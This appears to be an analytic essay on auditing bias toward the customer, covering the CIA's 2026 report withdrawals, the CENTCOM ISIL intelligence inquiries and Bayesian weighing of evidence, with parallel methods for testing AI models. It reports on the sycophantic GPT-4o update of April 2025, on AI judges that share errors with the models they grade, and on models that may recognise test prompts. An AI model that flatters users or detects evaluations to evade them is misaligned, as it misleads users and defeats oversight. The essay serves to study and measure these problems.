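Brian O'Neill, a former senior CIA officer, reviewed all three for The Contrarian. He found that they made clear judgments, cited reporting and gave no policy advice. Lawfare's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* quotes other former officials as suggesting that the documents "simply reflected the policy priorities of past administrations". O'Neill worries that analysts will learn from the withdrawals which conclusions bring punishment. In his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence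 Products* (2026), Mark Warner, the Senate committee's leading Democrat, objected that a politically appointed board should not decide which analysis is acceptable.

Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the decision. He said he had been returning such reports for years because "they contain no intelligence", according to KRDO. His complaint is about usefulness, but a useless report can still be independent. The former officials' defence is also incomplete, because a customer may properly choose the subject and an analyst can still slant the conclusion to suit the customer. To show that this happened, the CIA would need to identify the sentences that went beyond the evidence, which its public statement does not do.

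The statement also doesn't explain how the board chose the 19 reports. If the board looked mainly for subjects the administration disliked, it could have missed equally slanted reports on subjects the administration favours. The former officials have loyalties too, since they are defending work done to the standards of their own profession. A fairer review would mix the 19 with reports on subjects such as border security or Iran, and have reviewers score them all by the same rules.

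### When users do the reviewing

OpenAI faced a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests had generally looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response.

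User approval is a poor check for deference, since users may like an answer because it bends toward them. In this case, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it later concluded that the changes had probably weakened the signal limiting sycophancy. The user approval that helped clear the model for release had therefore also helped shape it.

The testers' remark that something was "slightly off" was a good reason to run a user-view test, which could have measured what they had noticed. It doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored a known fault, because the remark could have meant many things, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. OpenAI later promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. This is the company's account of its own decision, and outsiders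 can't inspect the original test results, though its admission of a mistake is more credible than a claim of success would be.

### AI models as judges

Examiners often use one AI model to grade another, because people can't read thousands of answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 and human experts preferred the same one of two answers 85 percent of the time, leaving out ties. The experts agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65 percent of cases. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but swapping the order is still a simple and useful check on newer judges.

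Agreement was even higher in the SYCON Bench debates, where the judge only had to name the side a reply supported. For subtler questions, the result can depend on the choice of judge, as it did when Young compared ways of classifying whether reasoning traces acknowledged a professor's hint.

A high agreement rate can also mislead when bends are rare. If careful human readers find a bend in 5 of 100 pairs of answers, a useless judge that never reports one will still agree with them 95 percent of the time. Examiners should therefore report how many of the human-identified bends the judge also found, and how often it reported a bend where the readers saw none.

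The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves.

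These shared mistakes distort some measurements more than others. Suppose a judge is biased toward good news and rates every assessment of the partner army 10 points less optimistic than it is. The judge will rate a rosy assessment as balanced, but the 10 points cancel when we compare the answers given to an optimist and a pessimist. If the judge also sees each user's opinion, it may defer to both users and rate each answer as reasonable for the person who received it, and that error does not cancel.

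### Deciding the rules before looking

A reviewer who chooses the rules after reading the documents can choose rules that produce a welcome finding. Before reading, she should write down which documents she will examine, what counts as a change, and what result would count against her suspicion. For the 2016 assessment, a reviewer could have defined "pressure" in advance as an explicit order, or as anything from a superior that made dissent harder. The Senate committee's finding fits the narrow definition, and the CIA's concerns fit the broad one.

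Senators had disagreed over the word "pressure" in 2004, after officials repeatedly sent analysts back to look for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that the Senate Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, saw no evidence of "undue pressure", while its leading Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, disagreed.

The next American inquiry also needs such rules. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, plans to investigate whether analysts censored themselves under Trump. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, he has already promised to "tell the story of the patriots who were fired" for contradicting the president. He may be right about them, but he has announced a conclusion before the inquiry has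 begun.

Rules written in advance can still be bad. DoD OIG's rule against counting added paragraphs left any good news in them out of the count, no matter how consistently the office applied it. A reviewer may also find something important that the rules don't cover, such as a reference to an unverified dossier. She should report it, but say that she had not planned to look for it.

### Hiding the labels

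Reviewers can't favour a version if they don't know which one it is. For drafts, a clerk can put the first and published texts in the same format, label them A and B at random, and ask a reviewer which makes the Iraqi army look stronger. The examiner reveals which came first only after recording the answer. The earlier comparison of an AI model's answers to an optimist and a pessimist works the same way, because removing the users' statements hides which user each answer was for.

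The text may reveal the labels. An answer that begins "As you rightly suspected" shows the user's view, and an unfinished sentence suggests a first draft. The examiner can remove such phrases, but in an AI answer they may themselves be deference, so she should count them separately. Asking the judge to guess each user's view is an imperfect check for remaining clues, because if the model gave the optimist a more optimistic answer, the judge could guess correctly from that alone.

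Blinding also hides when each version was written, which the reviewer eventually needs to know to decide whether new intelligence justified an edit. It helps if she scores the direction of the changes first, then learns the dates and examines the reasons. Blinding fails for famous cases, because no American intelligence officer could read the 2016 assessment without recognising it. Even a reviewer who doesn't know the labels may share the authors' assumptions.

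### Reviewers with different customers

Suppose the president's staff conclude that his predecessor's officials raised an estimate by 20 points, and the opposition's staff put the figure at 5. If each side errs only in the direction that suits it, the true figure lies between 5 and 20. That range may be too wide to settle the argument, but it is more informative than either number alone. The true figure may fall outside the range if both sides make the same mistake, such as not noticing that a draft is missing.

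Reviewers should also work separately, so that they can't negotiate a shared answer. The Senate committee did this when it commissioned research on the Russian social media accounts. DiResta recalls that the teams didn't know who else was taking part, yet the two that finished found similar things. Their agreement is useful evidence against bias in just one team. But both worked from data that the platforms had supplied, so neither could correct for anything missing from it.

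Using AI judges from different developers offers some of the same protection, but less than it seems to if the models share training data and make similar errors. Adding a few human readers with differing views of the partner army would be valuable. They should score the same answers independently, and the examiner should publish their disagreements, not just the majority's choice.

### Letting others check

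Publishing the drafts, the scoring rules and the individual scores would let critics repeat a review, but secrecy often prevents this in intelligence work. Burr and Warner's committee redacted the vast majority of its 2020 volume, according to *Senate Intel Releases New Report on Intel Community Assessment of Russian Interference* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2020). The CIA has released only three of the 19 reports it faulted in 2026. It also planned to delete the withdrawn reports from its databases, according to *CIA retracts 19 intel reports over bias concerns* (Nagaland Post). Unless the agency keeps archived copies, later reviewers won't be able to check whether it was right to withdraw them.

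Partial publication can also mislead, because whoever chooses the documents can choose the ones that help their side. Where secrecy is necessary, an agency could give the full set to cleared reviewers from both parties and publish each reviewer's scores without the text. The public would still have to trust those reviewers, but could see where they disagreed.

A developer can more easily publish its test questions, the model's answers and the judge's instructions, but later models may train on the questions and learn to recognise them. To guard against this, the developer can hold back a fresh set for the next test and give it to an outside examiner, whose next contract should not depend on the developer.

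## Combining the evidence and wording the finding

In August 2016 a task force of the House of Representatives reported that Central Command's intelligence on the war against ISIL had been too optimistic. Less than six months later, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that he had not found systematic or intentional distortion. The two inquiries addressed different questions, and many of their findings agree, even though their conclusions sound contradictory.

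### One command, two verdicts

The House Joint Task Force (2016) mainly examined the effect. It compared the command's assessments of four campaigns in Iraq with those of other agencies and found them consistently more positive, and typically more optimistic than events justified. Weekly and monthly products written for the command's senior leaders were also generally more positive than similar products that General Austin was unlikely to see. This last comparison is in principle the best evidence from either inquiry, because it comes close to changing the customer while keeping the evidence the same. But the public report gives no counts or examples and doesn't say who wrote the other products.

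The comparison with events is weaker than it sounds, because if the task force happened to choose campaigns that went badly, even a forecaster who had given fair odds would look too hopeful. The comparison with other agencies avoids this problem because they were all assessing the same battles, but they may not have had the same evidence. A Defense Intelligence Agency official told DoD OIG that General Grove, the command's director of intelligence, often cited field reports that the agency hadn't seen. But the Joint Staff's director of intelligence said he had reviewed the same sources as the command and was less positive than it was.

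The task force interviewed ten people, five of them analysts, and spoke to the first complainant by phone. Defense Department officials sat in on the interviews. Four more analysts declined to take part, and the department supplied only some of the products the task force requested. DoD OIG had 120 witnesses, millions of files and a random sample. But it relied on officials' impressions to compare the command with other agencies, and Fine acknowledged that those officials had made no systematic comparison. The task force therefore had the more direct test of whether judgments were distorted, while DoD OIG had much better evidence about how any distortion came about and whether it was intended.

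The inquiries also used different standards. The House Joint Task Force "substantiated" that the leaders' changes had led to products at odds with the judgments of many senior analysts. That description would also fit an editor who corrects a mistaken analyst. For falsification, the gravest charge, DoD OIG required that leaders or analysts knew a product was inaccurate. Its conclusion on distortion combined effect with intention in the phrase "systematic or intentional", so it did not rule out a moderate, unintended lean.

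Both inquiries pointed to the weight leaders gave to reports from the troops and advisers working with Iraqi forces as the likely channel for any bias. None of the task force's interviewees gave an example of such a report making an assessment gloomier. DoD OIG found a slide on which Gregory Ryckman, Grove's deputy, had told an analyst "NEVER" to comment on certain Iraqi actions without confirmation from the forward headquarters. He later softened this to "VERY SELDOM". The investigators concluded that leaders had sometimes left out unconfirmed intelligence when they could have included it with a caveat. Requiring this confirmation can tilt an assessment without anyone intending it, because advisers training an army have a stake in its progress and may be slower to confirm its failures.

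Neither inquiry established a motive. Some of the task force's witnesses thought the leaders wanted control, while others saw a legitimate response to a crisis. Officials outside the command also disagreed about how optimistic its assessments were. Some saw no great difference between them and other agencies' assessments, but one intelligence official deployed with the campaign told DoD OIG that most were feasible, though probably at the "most aspirational side of the spectrum".

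The evidence favours a modest optimistic lean, probably caused in part by the preference for field reports, but does not prove that it was intentional. Each inquiry reached the conclusion that better suited its own side. The task force's three members were Republicans examining a Democratic president's war, and DoD OIG belongs to the department it was investigating. The points they agree on are therefore more credible than either inquiry's main conclusion, although both used the same ODNI survey as their evidence of analysts' distrust.

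### What each method can contribute

No single method covers effect, channel and intention, which is why an examiner usually needs several.

| Method | Effect | Channel | Intention | Value of a null result | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft comparison | Shows changes made in review | Only if reviewers signed their edits | Rarely | Low when few edits are relevant | Misses self-censorship |
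| Coordination record | Only alongside dated drafts | Often | Sometimes, in people's own words | High for orders that many people had to receive | People gave the instruction aloud |
| Interviews and surveys | Weak evidence | Provides leads to check | Sometimes | High for open orders, low for subtle pressure | Analysts don't notice their own bending |
| User-view test | Measures its size | Shows that the stated view matters, but not how | No | High with many realistic questions and several wordings | The model recognises the test |
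| Reasoning trace | Only alongside paired prompts | Sometimes | No | Low unless the model usually mentions influences | The examiner treats silence as independence |
| Comparison across producers or training stages | Can reveal a bias shared by all users | Can narrow it to an office or a training stage | No | Low when producers share sources or stages share data | The evidence or abilities also differ |

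For an AI model, whether the bias toward the customer was intended is a question about the developer. Someone at the company may have known that a change in training would reward agreement, or nobody may have noticed. Running the model again can't show which happened, so the examiner needs to see the company's records or talk to its staff.

### Turning a null result into a probability

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 0.25) that an intelligence office is bending its assessments of the partner army by enough to matter. She compares drafts with published versions, using a test that has a 50 percent chance of detecting a bend that large and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, and finds no sign of bending.

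The likelihood ratio is the probability of this result if the office is bending its assessments, divided by its probability if the office isn't:

(1 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.56

Multiplying her odds by this ratio gives

0.25 × 0.56 ≈ 0.14, a probability of 12 percent

Next she reads a survey in which many analysts complain of distortion. If she judges that so many complaints are twice as likely in an office that bends its assessments, the odds double:

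0.14 × 2 ≈ 0.28, a probability of 22 percent

She is now slightly more suspicious than when she began. If she reported only that the draft comparison had "not substantiated" the allegation, many readers would assume she had largely ruled it out. A null result from a test with 90 percent power would have been more reassuring. It would have lowered the probability from 20 percent to about 3 percent, and the complaints would then have raised it only to about 5 percent.

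The ratio for the complaints is the hardest number to choose, because every office has some analysts who complain. Major General Quantock told the House Armed Services Committee that 41 percent of Central Command's respondents were dissatisfied in 2015, compared with an average of 23 percent across the combatant commands. Bad management could also explain the gap, so the examiner should try several ratios. In the example, a ratio of 1.2 would give a final probability of 14 percent, and a ratio of 4 would give 36 percent.

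### Sources that fail together

An examiner can multiply likelihood ratios in this way only if the sources are independent given whether the office is bending its assessments, and they seldom are. Suppose she also has critical interviews and a formal complaint, and counts each as doubling the odds, as the survey did. She would multiply the odds by eight instead of two and reach a probability of 53 percent. But if all three sources describe the same few incidents, they may deserve little more weight than the survey alone, which left her at 22 percent.

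At Central Command, complaints from different analysts may have reflected the same few incidents. DoD OIG attributed part of the analysts' distrust to a few incidents that became widely known, such as Grove rebuking an officer in front of a large audience over a briefing slide. Among the 71 written comments in the survey, the House Joint Task Force counted four that alleged delays or changes to avoid contradicting officials' testimony to Congress, and all four may concern the same event.

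Null results can also share a weakness. Suppose the examiner's initial 20 percent consists of a 10 percent chance that editors are bending the text and a 10 percent chance that analysts are censoring themselves. Her draft comparison has a 90 percent chance of catching the editors. It can't detect self-censorship, so in that case it gives a positive result only at its false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Its average power is 50 percent, as before. She then searches the emails, a test with the same strengths and the same blind spot.

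If both checks find nothing, the probability is 11 percent, barely lower than the 12 percent after one check. Multiplying the odds by 0.56 twice gives 7 percent, which is too low. Nearly all of the remaining suspicion concerns self-censorship, which neither check can detect, so any number of further checks with the same limitation would leave the probability at about 11 percent. To learn more, the examiner needs a method that can detect self-censorship.

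An examiner of an AI model faces the same difficulty when she uses one set of prompts for several checks. The user-view test, the comparison with a stranger's opinion and the reasoning traces may all look reassuring if the model recognises those prompts as a test. Before multiplying two ratios, she should ask whether a single fault could have produced both results.

### An order of work for people

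An auditor of people has to work with records that may disappear and witnesses who influence one another. The following order limits both problems.

1. Preserve the drafts, emails and backups as soon as a complaint arrives. At Central Command the first complaint was dated 28 May 2015, but DoD OIG sent its preservation notice on 3 September. An earlier notice might have saved some deleted drafts before the backups expired.
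2. Ask the complainants which products and dates they mean, and what they think the customer wanted. Then write down how large a lean would matter and how many products the test needs to detect it.
3. Draw a random sample and have two readers score the drafts without knowing which came first. They should do this before hearing any testimony about particular edits.
4. Compare the published products with other agencies' assessments, and with products that the same office wrote for other readers. This can reveal a bend that was already present in the first drafts.
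5. Follow the important changes through the emails and comments, and check whether new intelligence arrived in between.
6. Interview the people involved, with the documents at hand. Include analysts whom nobody named, and ask everyone what they left out.
7. Combine the results under several assumptions, treating sources that depend on the same incidents as one.

### An order of work for a model

An auditor of a model can repeat most of her tests, so she can measure the effect first and investigate its cause afterwards.

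1. Save the disputed answer with its full prompt, reasoning trace, model version and settings, because the developer may change or withdraw the model.
2. Choose the questions, the wordings and the smallest swing that would matter.
3. Check the prompts for realism before going further, because recognition could spoil every later step.
4. Run the user-view test in both directions, with a neutral baseline.
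5. If the answers swing, attribute the same opinion to an equally qualified stranger and compare the shifts. Whatever the result, check that the model responds to clear new evidence.
6. Read the reasoning traces in pairs to look for a channel.
7. Compare the model with an earlier training stage, and its answers with forecasts from people outside the rater population, to look for biases that all users receive.
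8. Ask the developer which answers it rewarded in training and what its staff knew about the effect. Among these steps, only this one can provide good evidence of intention.

She should repeat steps 3 to 6 after each update.

### Writing the conclusion

Fine worded his conclusion carefully, but people understood it very differently. At the House Armed Services Committee hearing, the chairwoman asked whether he had said that the leaders distorted the products, and he corrected her. Later that afternoon Neil Wiley, the Defense Intelligence Agency's director of analysis, told the same members that the investigation had found "no lack of integrity".

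The press was divided too. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the investigation had concluded that no senior officials deliberately distorted intelligence. The headline of BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report* said that the military had "spun" its intelligence to make ISIS (another name for ISIL) seem weaker. The article also said the House task force had found that leaders watered down assessments to support the Obama administration's account of the war, although the task force had left their motives open.

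An examiner can prevent some of this confusion by describing the effect, the channel and the intention in separate sentences, and by stating what her methods could have missed. The table gives two examples, one based on the public evidence from Central Command and the other on an invented user-view test with a null result.

| | Central Command | Invented test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | "Some outside officials found the command's products more optimistic than their own. In our sample, more edits made ISIL look weaker than stronger, but the difference was not statistically significant." | "On 200 open forecasts, the average swing toward the user's view was 1 point, with a 95 percent interval from −2.5 to 4.5." |
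| Channel | "Leaders relied heavily on field reports and sometimes left out intelligence that the field had not confirmed." | "We found no clear swing and therefore did not identify a channel." |
| Intention | "We found no evidence that leaders meant to mislead, but we could establish the reason for the edits in only one of the 32 products with tone-changing edits." | "We had no access to the developer's records and reached no conclusion about intention." |
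| Power | "Our sample could have missed a moderate lean, especially in edits about Iraqi forces." | "The test had about an 80 percent chance of detecting an average swing of 5 points." |
| Untested biases | "We did not measure how far analysts had softened their own first drafts." | "The test could not detect optimism that the model shows to every user, and we did not test long conversations." |

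The examiner should also publish her likelihood ratios, because readers will start with different degrees of suspicion. In the earlier calculation, the null draft comparison and the survey together multiplied the odds by about 1.1. A reader who started at 20 percent should end at 22 percent, and one who started at 50 percent should end at 53 percent. Neither has much reason to change his mind, and neither could have learned that from a finding of "not substantiated."
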